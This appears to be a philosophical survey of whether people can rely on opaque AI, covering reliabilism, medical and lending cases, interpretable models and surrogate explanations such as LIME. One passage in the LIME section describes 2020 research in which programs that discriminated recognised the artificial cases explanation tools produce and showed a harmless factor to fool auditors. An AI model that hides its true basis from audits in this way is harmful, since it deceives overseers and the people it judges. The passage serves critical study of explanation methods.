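Some instruments depend on a physical process. In a Geiger counter, a particle of radiation passing through a gas knocks an electron loose, which knocks more electrons loose, until there is enough charge to detect. The user can rely on the reading because the radiation causes it, even if she doesn't understand the process. Galileo improved his telescopes before anyone could properly explain how their lenses worked. To rely on such an instrument, people only need to establish the conditions in which it works.

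Duede says that a deep learning model's reliability depends on the function it has learned and not on a physical law, even though the model runs on a physical computer. A tumour does affect the model's output, because it absorbs X-rays and so changes the image. One could raise this as an objection, but physical law explains only how the image is formed, and the model may still respond to the wrong part of it.

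Test results are also a better guide to new cases for a thermometer than for an image classifier. Someone who has checked a mercury thermometer at 20 and 30 degrees can be fairly confident in its reading at 25, because mercury expands smoothly. Testing an image classifier on two photographs gives much less assurance about a third, even if it looks almost the same. The sticker that made classifiers report a toaster is an extreme example.

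Other instruments, such as computer simulations, follow a procedure based on theory. Duede thinks a scientist can justifiably rely on a simulation even if she can't check every step, because she knows why its method of solving the equations works. But she doesn't know what principles, if any, a deep learning model implements, or when those principles fail. Current methods for interpreting models mostly show how a model responds to particular inputs. Duede thinks these methods may still help to justify reliance, but they don't provide this general knowledge.

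An expert's reliability, unlike an instrument's, depends on having good reasons for what they claim. If a radiologist is reliable, it is usually because she reasons well from what she sees. Duede argues that scientists have a different relation to the process behind a model's output, so they can't rely on a model in the way they rely on a colleague.

He nevertheless thinks that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, and that philosophers need a new account of why. Computational reliabilism might be part of that account, because it requires more than a test score. Its defenders would still have to show that good research practice and debate can uncover the failures that ordinary tests miss.

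### Grave errors and missing indicators

Durán and Pozzi themselves raise two objections to computational reliabilism. In one, a diagnostic system's diagnoses generally match those of human oncologists, but it classifies a patient with cancer as healthy. Computational reliabilism allows for occasional errors, so the system still counts as reliable. Durán and Pozzi ask whether doctors may keep relying on it or must reconsider the conditions in which they use it.

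Whether the hospital should keep using the program after a mistake depends on why the program made it. If the hospital expected the program to miss about one cancer in a hundred, one miss isn't by itself a reason to stop using it. But suppose an investigation finds that the program misses nearly every tumour behind an implant. The hospital has learned that it was using the wrong reference class, and it should immediately stop relying on the program for women with implants, even though the program's overall record has hardly changed.

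The hospital also has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose that among 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer, one program misses 3 cancers and raises 900 false alarms, while a second misses 12 cancers and raises 200 false alarms. The second program makes far fewer mistakes, but nine more women go home with an undetected cancer. The hospital can't tell from a record of accuracy how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch those nine cancers.

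Durán and Pozzi call their other objection the "tyranny of the few". People rarely have all the relevant indicators for a system, so the few they do have may influence their judgement too much. It isn't clear how many they need. Durán and Pozzi say their view has the advantage that indicators come from independent sources, but in practice the sources aren't always independent. If a company tests its program on one set of scans, publishes the results and submits the same results to a regulator, a hospital may think it has three pieces of evidence when it has only one.

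A hospital that has only the company's figures could run the program for six months without showing doctors its results, while radiologists read the scans as usual. The hospital would get independent evidence at no risk to patients. But if it screened 5,000 women in that time, it would see only about 30 cancers, and even if the program found them all, its true miss rate could still be as high as about one in ten.

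## The view that reliance needs an explanation

Testing the mammogram program on more women would give the hospital a more precise miss rate, but it would not reveal faults caused by a misleading pattern that the test cases share with the cases the program learned from. This is one reason many researchers think people need an explanation, and not only a good score, before they rely on an AI system. Two other reasons are that people whom a system judges, such as rejected loan applicants, need reasons they can dispute or act on, and that a doctor who uses a system every day needs to know when to ignore it.

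### Right answers on the wrong grounds

In the mid-1990s, researchers on a large medical project trained several kinds of program to predict which pneumonia patients would die. They hoped that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home, which is safer for them and cheaper. Neural networks did best. On one set of patients, they had a 0.86 chance of rating a random patient who died as riskier than a random patient who survived, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, an older method that adds up weighted factors. The researchers still decided that the networks were too risky to use.

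*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how a less accurate program that produced readable rules learned that asthma *lowers* a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger, but according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a 2017 talk about the project, they thought carefully about the rule and said it was probably a true pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

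The rule therefore gave correct predictions for asthmatic patients who received intensive care. But the hospital wanted to know what would happen to patients it sent home, and for someone with asthma, the program's low estimate of risk could be fatal. An ordinary accuracy test could not reveal this problem, because the asthmatic patients in the test had also received intensive care and mostly survived. A program that treated asthma as protective would score better on such a test, and adding more patients treated the same way would only have confirmed the rule. The aspirin trials behind London's defence of unexplained treatments avoid this problem because they compare patients who take the drug with similar patients who don't.

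The researchers inferred that the neural networks must have learned the asthma rule because a weaker program had, though nobody found the rule inside a network. They knew how to fix it, for example by retraining the networks without asthmatic patients, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. Pregnant women with pneumonia may also receive more aggressive care, so a network might have learned to send them home too. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma rule, but the researchers only had to change one number to fix it.

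The networks were never used to decide patients' care, so the case shows how this kind of fault arises but not how often it does harm. It also shows that interpreting an explanation takes knowledge. When Caruana and colleagues trained a newer readable model on some of the old data, it rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective. They suspect the same cause, but say someone would have to investigate before removing either pattern.

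### Reasons for the people a system judges

In 2009, Washington, D.C., introduced a scoring model to identify poor teachers, and the city fired some teachers partly because of their scores. Those teachers couldn't find anyone to explain why. Even if the scores were very accurate on average, a teacher with a low score would have no way to show that hers was a mistake, or to learn what to do differently in her next job.

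The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh uses this case in *The Right to Explanation*. She holds that people have a right to something if it protects an important interest that is under threat, protects it better than the alternatives would, and imposes only burdens that nobody could reasonably reject. The interest here is "informed self-advocacy", which includes having a say in the rules, planning one's life to meet them, and challenging mistakes. It is especially important when institutions, such as welfare agencies and lenders, have power over people who can't realistically avoid them. It would be unfair to punish someone who had no way of finding out what the law required, and Vredenburgh thinks the same reasoning applies to other serious decisions.

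She says these institutions owe people two kinds of explanation, neither of which has to describe a network's calculations. One gives the rule and the main reasons for it, so that people can object to the rule or to how someone applied it. The other covers what people can do to get the result they want, such as which financial habits make borrowers more likely to repay.

Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that people need more than evidence that something went wrong. Behm, who had bipolar disorder, failed to get a series of low-skill jobs for which he was qualified. A friend told him he had scored "red" on a personality test, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants don't have a parent who is a lawyer. Unless an employer explains what a score is supposed to measure and why it matters for the job, few applicants could tell that it was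 a bad way to choose staff.

A fairly general explanation can be enough. The Australian government's program for detecting welfare overpayments assumed that people earned their yearly income evenly. Someone who earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the rest would appear to earn 1,000 dollars a fortnight all year, including while she claimed benefits. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without learning how the program had handled their own files. To keep the burden on individuals low, Vredenburgh would also give them free help from experts, much as welfare offices assign caseworkers.

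Vredenburgh's proposal is harder to apply to a neural network. She suggests that institutions could explain one with a simpler model that gives similar answers, but she also says that false explanations are useless or harmful. Suppose a simpler model matches a lender's network on 95% of applicants, and the lender uses it to tell a man that he was refused because of his credit card debt. If he is among the other 5%, he may pay off the debt and be refused again. Vredenburgh accepts that some systems are too complex to explain well. When the stakes are high and a system distributes harms or entitlements, she would forbid an opaque procedure that gives people no chance to learn how to comply. She allows vaguer explanations for benefits such as jobs, where it matters more that all applicants are equally well informed.

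This argument concerns what institutions owe people, which is separate from whether a system's predictions are good. A bank could have excellent grounds for relying on a program and still owe its applicants reasons.

### Knowing when to ignore the system

The pneumonia records also listed a heart rate of zero for 91% of patients. The hospitals had entered zero whenever the rate seemed normal or nobody had measured it, so the data contained no patient with a recorded rate between 40 and 120. If a doctor at another hospital entered a healthy rate of 80, the model would still produce a risk estimate, though its training data contained no such value. A test on records from the same hospitals would not have revealed this gap, but Caruana and colleagues noticed it because their model produces a graph of risk against heart rate, and the graph had an odd shape.

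Developers can remove a bad rule about asthma before anyone uses a program, but they can't remove every limit on where it works, so users have to recognise some of those limits themselves. Often they need to know very little about the program to do this. The pneumonia model uses 46 facts about a patient, but not whether anyone is at home to call an ambulance. A doctor who has seen the list knows she must consider this herself.

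In other cases she needs to know why the system works, like the car owner who knows that cold weakens an old battery and so expects trouble on a cold day. Suppose the passenger in the self-driving car knew that it gets its information about lane closures mainly from a map that the manufacturer updates every night. Even if the car had handled every closure so far, she would have a good reason to close her laptop when she saw workers putting out cones, because the map might not show the new closure yet.

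### Models that people can read

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that when the stakes are high, people should stop explaining opaque models after the fact and use models that are interpretable from the start. She pointed out that a post hoc explanation must be wrong about some cases, because if it always matched the original model, nobody would need the original. Users generally don't know which cases it gets wrong. Afroogh and colleagues likewise say that a second model built to explain the first is either unfaithful to it or not known to be faithful.

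This is a strong objection to using a simple model as a stand-in for a complicated one, but a weaker objection to explanations that aren't meant to be complete. For example, "The car braked because its radar detected a lorry" could be true even though nobody could rebuild the car's software from it.

The model that Caruana and colleagues built is a good example of what Rudin wants. It calculates a risk score by adding separate terms:

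score = baseline + Σ *fⱼ*(*xⱼ*) + Σ *fᵢⱼ*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*)

Each *fⱼ* depends on one fact about the patient, such as her age, and a doctor can read it as a graph. Each *fᵢⱼ* depends on a pair of facts, such as age and cancer, and appears as a coloured map. The score is the logarithm of the odds of death, so a patient whose risk is otherwise 10% has a score of about −2.2. Being 86 adds 0.35, which raises her risk to about 14%. A doctor can remove the asthma rule by setting the asthma term to zero.

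Making the model readable doesn't seem to have reduced its accuracy. It scored 0.858 on the pneumonia data, compared with 0.846 and 0.849 for two opaque methods that combine many decision trees. The neural network from the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, which would make it roughly as good as the readable model. On a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, the readable model and the better opaque method both scored about 0.783.

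Other studies of this kind of data have had similar results. Rudin cites a model with a few rules about age, sex and past offences that predicted rearrests in Florida about as well as COMPAS, a commercial program that can use more than a hundred factors. In 2025, Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of readable additive model with seven common alternatives on twenty sets of tabular data, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Rudin's explanation is that when each column of a table already means something, many different models do almost equally well, so at least one of them is likely to be simple.

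Photographs and text are different, because a single pixel means almost nothing by itself. Nobody has a readable model that can write like a large language model, or one that could replace the networks the passenger's car uses to detect the road. Even additive models become hard to read as they grow. The one for hospital readmission has more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues could show the six that mattered most for each of three patients, but a doctor looking for another rule like the one about asthma would have to check thousands of graphs.

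### Are people any easier to explain?

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) argues that critics of opaque AI hold it to a standard that people don't meet. Much human judgement depends on hunches and first impressions, and people often invent reasons afterwards without realising it. A loan officer may say that he refused an applicant because of her income, when he was really put off by her clothes. Young (2022), for the British Psychological Society, describes research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues that supports part of this argument. The researchers think people worry more about opaque algorithms than about opaque human decisions because people wrongly believe they understand how others decide.

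Zerilli and colleagues are especially critical of a 2018 report by a House of Lords committee. The committee called it unacceptable to use AI that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system can give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions, even if this requirement delayed the use of neural networks. Zerilli and colleagues think such rules could keep better tools out of the fields that would gain most from them.

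They still support a right to explanation, as long as the explanation gives the kind of reasons people give each other. If Mary stays home on Saturday night, her friends want to hear that she is saving for a house. An account of her neurons would be useless to them. Similarly, a loan applicant needs to know which considerations counted against her, and she couldn't learn that from the network's weights.

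The pneumonia case partly supports this view. The doctors could see the danger from one short sentence about asthma, without following any calculations. But that sentence had to describe accurately how the program worked. If the program had given a respectable but false reason, as people sometimes do, the doctors would not have learned of the danger. An explanation of a program should therefore be about as detailed as the explanations people give, but it must be more accurate.

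In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill objects to a different step. He takes the argument to be that opaque AI is at least as transparent as people, and that if so, it is a mistake to want it to be more transparent. Hill rejects the second claim, which does look like the weaker one. Courts put up with hidden motives in judges because they can't see into judges' heads, but that is no reason to put up with similar opacity in a machine if its makers could make it more transparent.

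*Algorithmic and human decision making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2021) defends a double standard. Its example is Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max 8 that crashed, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor sent a false reading to the software that adjusted the plane's angle, and the software pushed the nose down. Saying that the software "believed" the plane was going up would be equally true of many different designs. To prevent another crash, engineers had to know that this design depended heavily on a single sensor.

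Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that such explanations can matter for people too, for example when a neurological disorder makes someone swear involuntarily. But scientists know far less about how a brain produces decisions than engineers know about how most software does. People also choose how to design software, which makes them more responsible for what it does than for what another person does. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that software should meet a higher standard by default, though a large enough benefit could outweigh this.

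Their point about feasibility is weakest for the systems that cause most of the controversy. Engineers could trace the Boeing fault to a design decision, but they often can't do this for a neural network's mistake. Their point about responsibility is stronger. Unlike the workings of a judge's brain, a model's opacity can be someone's choice, and a company that sells an opaque model when a readable one would work just as well should have to defend that choice.

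### What tests can do instead

A more careful test could have exposed the asthma rule without examining the network's internal workings. A tester could take real patients' records, change "no asthma" to "asthma" and see whether the predicted risk falls. With 46 facts per patient, she could easily try each fact and all 1,035 pairs. But the records used to predict hospital readmissions contain 3,956 facts, which make nearly eight million pairs, and a doctor would have to judge which results were medically wrong. The tester would also produce a partial explanation, since she would learn what the network would have predicted if the patient had been different.

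A clinical trial could reveal the same fault, but only by sending asthmatic patients home. Caruana and colleagues note that changing or randomising patients' care just to get better data usually isn't ethical. Doctors therefore need a way to find dangerous rules before a trial begins.

Testing can also identify many of the cases in which users should ignore a system. A hospital that tests a program on blurred scans and old machines can publish a list of conditions in which it fails, and software can warn a doctor when a patient's data look unlike anything in the training records. She can follow the warning without knowing the reason for it. Neither the list nor the warning will help with a condition that nobody thought to test and that the software doesn't recognise as unusual.

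Tests are least able to replace the reasons institutions owe to individuals. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, doubts that automated systems can provide the explanations people want from them, and proposes judging the systems by their outcomes instead. That could protect many people who would never file a complaint. If an audit showed that a lender refused reliable borrowers from one neighbourhood far more often than from another, a regulator could step in without requiring proof from any of them. But suppose the audit finds that the lender's program is accurate and fair across ten thousand loans, and one woman's application fails because a stranger's unpaid debt is on her file. She can't correct the mistake until someone tells her that the debt counted against her.

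## What an explanation must supply to give understanding

Suppose the lender writes to tell the woman that an unpaid debt counted against her. She will probably feel that she now understands the refusal. Whether she does depends partly on whether the letter describes the program correctly, and partly on what she can work out from it. If she can tell that removing the debt from her file would have changed the result, and that a slightly higher salary wouldn't have, she understands a good deal.

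### Kinds of understanding

According to Fleisher's *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), philosophers of science disagree about whether understanding is a form of knowledge, but most think it comes in degrees. A student who learns Newton's mechanics understands to some extent why things fall, even though relativity is more accurate and a physicist has a better understanding.

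Fleisher adopts a definition of understanding based mainly on the work of the philosopher Angela Potochnik. Like Strevens, he says that a person understands why something happened if she grasps an explanation of it. He adds that the explanation consists of information about causal patterns, and that grasping it means accepting that information and being able to use it. On this view, one thing causes another if changing only the first would change the second in a range of circumstances.

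Such an explanation may cover only one output, like the bank's refusal. The woman with the debt doesn't need to understand the whole model, but an auditor may want to. That includes understanding how the model treats income, debt and age and how these interact for any applicant. Philosophers call this objectual understanding, which Stuart's *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* describes as grasping enough of the relations that unify a subject.

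Much everyday use requires even less. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo and the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld describe functional understanding as knowing what a thing is supposed to do without knowing how it does it. A loan officer may know that the program estimates whether people will repay personal loans, and so not use it for a bakery's business loan. This is enough while the program works normally, but it is little help when the program rejects an applicant she would have accepted, because she can't tell whether it has detected a real risk or made a mistake.

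She might also develop a practical skill. Stuart argues that a person can understand something by learning to deal with it well, even before anyone can put the method into words, as when a radiologist learns to spot tumours. After some years the loan officer might be good at sensing which of the program's refusals are mistakes. But she would have learned this from its past behaviour, so an update could make her skill unreliable without her noticing.

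### Creel's three forms of transparency

Giving people more information about a program doesn't automatically give them any of these kinds of understanding. It matters which information they get. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three forms of transparency and argues that a program can have any one of them without the others:

- *Functional transparency* is knowledge of which algorithm the program carries out, meaning the high-level rules by which it turns inputs into outputs.
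- *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm.
- *Run transparency* is knowledge of how the program actually ran on a particular occasion, including its hardware and data.

Climate models often lack functional transparency because programmers have patched them over the years with fixes that work but have no basis in theory. Cosmologists had a structural problem with two standard software packages that were supposed to calculate the same thing, and found errors in the code only when they compared the results. On balloon-borne telescopes, cosmic rays can corrupt the stored data. Reading the algorithm or the code would not reveal this fault, because it occurs only during the run.

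Creel says that an engineer who has all of a neural network's weights still lacks functional transparency, because she doesn't know how what the network has learned leads to its classifications. (Functional transparency is quite different from functional understanding, which doesn't require any knowledge of the rules.)

The form of transparency a person needs depends on what she wants to do. The woman with a stranger's debt on her file needs run transparency, because the mistake is in the data about her. A journalist who suspects the bank of penalising certain neighbourhoods needs functional transparency, and wouldn't learn much from one customer's file. Creel concludes that partial transparency is worth having when full transparency is impossible.

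### Fitting a simple model to an opaque one

Post hoc methods are meant to provide some functional transparency from the outside. Many build a simpler model, called a surrogate, that imitates the opaque one. A global surrogate imitates it for every input, while a local surrogate does so only for inputs close to the case being explained.

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a well-known local method. To explain why a network refused a loan, LIME makes many altered copies of the application, with a different salary in one and a different total debt in another. It runs the network on each copy and records the answer. It then fits a linear model to these answers, giving most weight to the copies that are most like the original. In its basic form, it chooses the numbers *w* in

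*g*(*z*) = *w*₀ + *w*₁*z*₁ + … + *wₘzₘ*

that minimise

Σₖ *πₖ* [*f*(*zₖ*) − *g*(*zₖ*)]².

Here *f*(*zₖ*) is the network's answer for copy *k*, *g*(*zₖ*) is the surrogate's, and *πₖ* is larger the more the copy resembles the original application. If the features are on comparable scales, those with the largest *w*'s matter most, and the applicant might see them as a bar chart.

LIME can expose a model that gets the right answers for bad reasons. In one demonstration, a model reliably distinguished photographs of wolves from those of huskies. LIME showed that the model was relying on snow in the background, which appeared in the wolf photographs it had learned from.

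Counterfactual methods don't need a surrogate. As Buijsman (2026) describes them, they look for the nearest alternative input that would produce a different, desired output. The applicant might learn, for example, that she would have got the loan if she had owed 2,000 dollars less.

### A surrogate that matches every past decision

Suppose a bank has 10,000 past applications from a town with two postcodes, north and south. Every applicant from the north earned more than 40,000 dollars a year, and every applicant from the south earned less. The bank's network uses only the postcode, approving everyone from the north and refusing everyone from the south.

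The bank fits a surrogate to these past decisions, and the surrogate's rule is to approve anyone who earns more than 40,000 dollars. The rule agrees with the network on all 10,000 applications. The bank tells a woman from the south, who earns 31,000 dollars, that it refused her because her income was too low. But the rule and the network give different answers as soon as her income or her postcode changes without the other:

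| Application | Postcode | Income | Income rule | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her application now | South | $31,000 | Refuse | Refuse |
| After a pay rise | South | $45,000 | Approve | Refuse |
| After moving house | North | $31,000 | Refuse | Approve |

If she believes the letter, she may work for a year to get a promotion, apply again and be refused again. She could not have foreseen this by checking the rule against more past applications of the same kind, because it would have matched those too.

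Fleisher and many computer scientists call a surrogate faithful if it gives the same outputs as the original model. The income rule is perfectly faithful to the past decisions by that standard, but not if a faithful explanation must describe what produced the output.

Real incomes and postcodes never match this neatly. But if they matched for 99% of applicants, the rule would still agree with the network 99% of the time, and anyone checking it might dismiss the other 1% as the small errors surrogates usually make.

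LIME could do better here, because it tests the network on invented applicants. If it raised a southern applicant's income and left her postcode alone, the test would show that income made no difference. LIME would lose this advantage if its designers always changed income and postcode together to make the invented applicants more realistic. A dishonest lender could also fool it. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built programs that discriminated against real people but used a harmless factor when they detected the artificial cases that explanation methods produce. LIME often reported the harmless factor.

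### Rationalisations or idealisations

Boris Babic and colleagues argued in 2021 that post hoc explanations are rationalisations, which give people a false impression of understanding a model. Fleisher restates the objection in what he considers its strongest form. A surrogate calculates its answers differently from the original model and sometimes gives different answers, so it probably doesn't provide much understanding. He accepts that surrogates have both faults but denies that this prevents them from providing understanding.

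He points out that scientists often learn from models they know are false. The ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas as if its molecules took up almost no space and didn't attract each other. No such gas exists, but learning the law gives a student some understanding of why tyre pressure rises on a hot day. Vampire bats feed regurgitated blood to hungry neighbours, and biologists explain this with a model in which pairs of bats repeatedly return favours. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. These false assumptions make it easier to see how returning favours can benefit a bat in the long run.

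Fleisher says that such idealisations help by making a model simple enough to follow, setting some factors to zero to show that they don't matter, and focusing attention on one causal pattern among many. He argues that LIME does all three.

The income rule leaves out postcode, the only thing that affects the applicant's result, so it doesn't explain that result, even though it seems to do all three things as well. It is simple, it gives postcode no effect, and it draws her attention to something she might be able to change. The gas law can ignore the attraction between molecules because, in a thin gas, the attraction hardly affects the pressure. A model can be false in many ways and still explain a result, but it has to be right about which changes would make a difference to that result.

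Fleisher can agree, because his definition requires an explanation to contain information about causal patterns. He also treats the three benefits only as fallible signs of a good idealisation, to be weighed along with how well the model predicts. His reply therefore counters the claim that surrogates can never provide understanding, but someone still has to find out whether a particular surrogate does. He admits that successful uses may currently be rare. For example, LIME and SHAP, another popular method, may identify different features as most important to the same decision.

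Physicists also know roughly when the gas law stops working, and have a more accurate equation for those conditions. An applicant usually doesn't know how far the explanation in a bank's letter applies. The bank can check that explanation by running its network on a million invented applicants, whereas biologists can't create an infinite population of asexual bats to check their model. The bank therefore has less excuse for not checking.

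### How much truth an explanation needs

Philosophers call an account of explanation factive if it requires explanations to be true. In a 2019 essay on the "pragmatic turn" in explainable AI, Andrés Páez argued that explanations of many machine learning models can't meet this requirement, because the simpler models people can follow only approximate the originals. He proposed asking instead how well a simpler model helps particular people understand the original for their own purposes.

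Adrian Erasmus and colleagues think that philosophers' existing accounts of explanation apply to neural networks as they do to natural phenomena, but Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, says this is a mistake. On one of these accounts, people explain an event by deducing it from a general law and the particular circumstances. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, report that Erasmus and colleagues treat a network's configuration as the law and its input as the circumstances, and deduce the output from them. Schuster and Boge doubt that a configuration counts as a law. Even if it does, a bank could send an applicant a complete and accurate printout of a network's millions of weights without helping her understand anything.

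Páez therefore seems right that truth isn't enough, but his standard doesn't make truth optional for every purpose. The income rule would be good enough for an accountant estimating how many loans the bank will approve next month, as long as income and postcode continue to match, but not for the applicant deciding whether to seek a promotion. A pragmatic standard gives the right result in both cases if it is based on what people can do with an explanation. The bank's letter might pass if the standard were based on how satisfied people felt.

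In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli also defends incomplete explanations for people who need to judge whether a decision was justified. He argues that an explanation is often good enough if it describes the system in terms of something like beliefs and goals, which people find easy to follow, and lets them predict the system's outputs significantly better than chance, including for new inputs.

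People explain each other's actions by beliefs and goals. For example, Mary stays home because she is saving for a house. Zerilli thinks people can explain a network's decisions in much the same way, by treating the patterns it has learned as its beliefs. Suppose a parole tool rates prisoners as high risk if they are over 21 and their offence scores above 8 out of 10 for seriousness, or if they have many previous offences or have behaved badly. A lawyer who knows this can predict that a well-behaved 18-year-old whose first offence scored 7 will get a low rating. If she knew that the tool also counted Hispanic heritage as a sign of criminality, she could challenge its ratings in court without following its calculations.

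The more important of the two conditions is that people can predict the system, but "better than chance" is too weak a standard. The income rule would predict nearly all of next month's decisions, because most new applicants will resemble the old ones. But it could also hide what the lawyer is looking for, since postcodes can reveal a lot about ethnicity.

One of Zerilli's own examples shows how easily this can go wrong. He cites a 2018 study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid as showing that people can predict the output of the risk tool COMPAS from only a prisoner's age and number of previous convictions. The study actually found that these two facts predict *reoffending* about as accurately as COMPAS does. Two programs can be equally accurate while making mistakes about different people, so this finding doesn't show how to predict COMPAS's scores, let alone what COMPAS relies on.

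### True of the model but false of the world

An explanation can report exactly what a model relies on and still mislead people about the world. The rule that asthma protects pneumonia patients accurately described what a program had learned, but asthma doesn't protect anyone from pneumonia. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) argues that improving the model or the explanation doesn't solve this problem. Reliability tests compare a model's predictions with what happens, and faithfulness tests compare an explanation with the model. Neither checks whether the model works the same way as the thing it predicts.

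Oh and Jin discuss networks that Alex DeGrave and colleagues trained to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Explanations of the networks correctly showed that they relied partly on the markers that label a patient's left and right sides. DeGrave and colleagues confirmed this by swapping the markers between positive and negative images, which changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The markers predicted the disease only because the positive and negative images came from different sources. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals. The explanations presented the markers the same way as cloudy areas in the lungs, so people needed to know about X-rays and disease to see that only the cloudy areas were a medical sign.

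In another case that Oh and Jin describe, sick patients lie differently on the table from healthy ones in every hospital that researchers can test. A model that detects posture would then give the same answers as one that detects disease, however many hospitals the researchers added. They could tell the two models apart with a sick patient positioned like a healthy one, but they would have to create that case, for example by editing an image. The applicant who gets a pay rise and stays in the south serves the same purpose in the loan example.

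Oh and Jin distinguish two ways of reading an explanation of a scientific model. On the strong reading, it shows how the world actually works. On the weak reading, it suggests how the world might work, which gives scientists a hypothesis to test. They reject the strong reading unless scientists have other evidence, because very different mechanisms can produce the same results. This holds even when the model is perfectly reliable and the explanation perfectly faithful to it. They think the weak reading also needs some outside support, such as an established theory or a possible experiment.

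Fleisher, Páez and Zerilli could accept this argument, since they are mainly concerned with understanding models. But it limits what the bank can tell people. Suppose the bank admits that its network uses only postcodes, and the network predicts repayment very well. The bank can truthfully tell the applicant that she would get the loan if she moved north, but it can't conclude that living in the south makes people default or that moving would make her more likely to repay.

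### The transparency regress

People who distrust a network because they can't see how it works also need a reason to trust the tool that explains it. LIME's results depend on how it alters the application, how many copies it makes and how it weights them. A second tool could check LIME, but then someone would have to vouch for the second tool, and so on, a problem called the transparency regress.

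Someone who thinks a tested record is enough could use the regress as an argument. People eventually have to accept some tool because it has worked well before, so they might as well accept the network for the same reason.

One reply is that researchers can test an explanation tool on faults that the network's accuracy score would hide. Ribeiro and colleagues planted such a fault in their wolf detector by choosing twenty training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, so they knew what LIME ought to find. An engineer could also build a network that uses only postcodes and see which tools wrongly report that it uses income. This doesn't end the regress with certainty, since a tool that finds snow may miss something subtler. But it gives people a reason to trust the tool, even though they don't yet have one to trust the network.

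The bank can answer some questions without another tool. As with the asthma rule, it can change one fact, here a southern applicant's income, and run the network again.

For most real networks, nobody knows the correct explanation in advance. Schuster and Boge call this the ground-truth problem and propose a partial solution based on robustness. Scientists have more confidence in a result if they can reach it by several methods that are prone to different errors. As the biologist Richard Levins put it, "truth is the intersection of independent lies". Schuster and Boge apply this idea to explanations in two ways:

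- *Explanation method robustness* concerns a single method. It should give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for different cases.
- *Explanatory robustness* concerns several methods with the same aim. They should agree about the same case, and their explanations should differ when the cases differ.

They state the first half of the first criterion as

if *d*′(*zᵢ*, *zⱼ*) < *ε*, then *d*(*X*(*zᵢ*), *X*(*zⱼ*)) < *δ*.

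Each *z* is an input and the model's output, and *X*(*z*) is the explanation of it. The two *d*'s measure how much the cases differ and how much the explanations differ, and the limits *ε* and *δ* depend on the context. The other half requires sufficiently different cases to get different explanations, though Schuster and Boge allow for rare exceptions. Without this requirement, a method could pass by giving every case the same explanation.

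Some existing methods come close to doing that. Saliency maps are meant to highlight the parts of an image that influenced a network's output. Researchers compared maps for trained networks with maps for networks that had random weights and had learned nothing, and many looked strikingly similar. Rudin gives the example of a dog photograph for which the maps for "husky" and "flute" look almost the same.

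Failing these tests is a good reason to distrust an explanation, but passing them is weaker evidence that it is correct, as Schuster and Boge acknowledge. If the bank fitted five different surrogates to its past decisions, all five might identify income as a factor. They could agree with each other, treat similar applicants alike and distinguish high earners from low earners, and still all be wrong. Their errors wouldn't be independent, because all five relied on records in which income and postcode always varied together. A single method that changed income alone would provide better evidence than all five combined. Schuster and Boge leave the question of how often robust explanations are correct to future experiments.

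### Predicting the effect of changes

An explanation should let a person predict what would happen if something changed, but different people need to know about different changes. The applicant needs to know about changes she could make herself. Fleisher defends LIME's focus on small changes partly because an applicant is more likely to earn slightly more than to transform her whole financial history. But a promotion that raises her salary by nearly half isn't a small change, and an explanation that is accurate near $31,000 may be wrong at $45,000.

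A counterfactual explanation can be true and still cover only one change. If a loan applicant learns that she would have got the loan with 2,000 dollars less debt, she doesn't know whether earning 2,000 dollars more would also have worked. The loan officer has to make predictions about many applicants, including unusual ones. An engineer who wants to remove postcodes from the network's inputs needs to predict what the network will use instead. If the records also list each applicant's nearest branch, retraining the network without postcodes might barely change its decisions.

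A tester could check whether an explanation has given the loan officer this ability by showing her new applications, changing one fact in each, asking what the network will decide, and comparing her answers with the network's decisions. The officer shouldn't have a copy of the network because, as Zerilli observes, a person can predict a system by simulating it and still not know why it behaves as it does. The test should also include unusual combinations, such as a high income in the south, since someone who believed the income rule would get all the ordinary cases right.

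Experiments would have to show whether people who do well on such a test also make better decisions with the program's advice. But an applicant who could pass the test would know, before she spent a year working for a promotion, that the promotion wouldn't get her the loan.

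## How people judge what a machine will do

Most people decide whether to rely on a machine without testing how well they understand it. A loan officer notices that a program has been right lately, or a passenger likes how smoothly her car brakes, and each forms an expectation of what the machine will do. Psychologists and engineers have studied where these expectations come from and how they go wrong.

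### Performance, process and purpose

In 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and it drifted off course for 24 hours without the crew stepping in. At some paper mills, operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, traces both kinds of mistake partly to trust that doesn't match what a machine can do.

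They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine. People base this attitude on three kinds of information:

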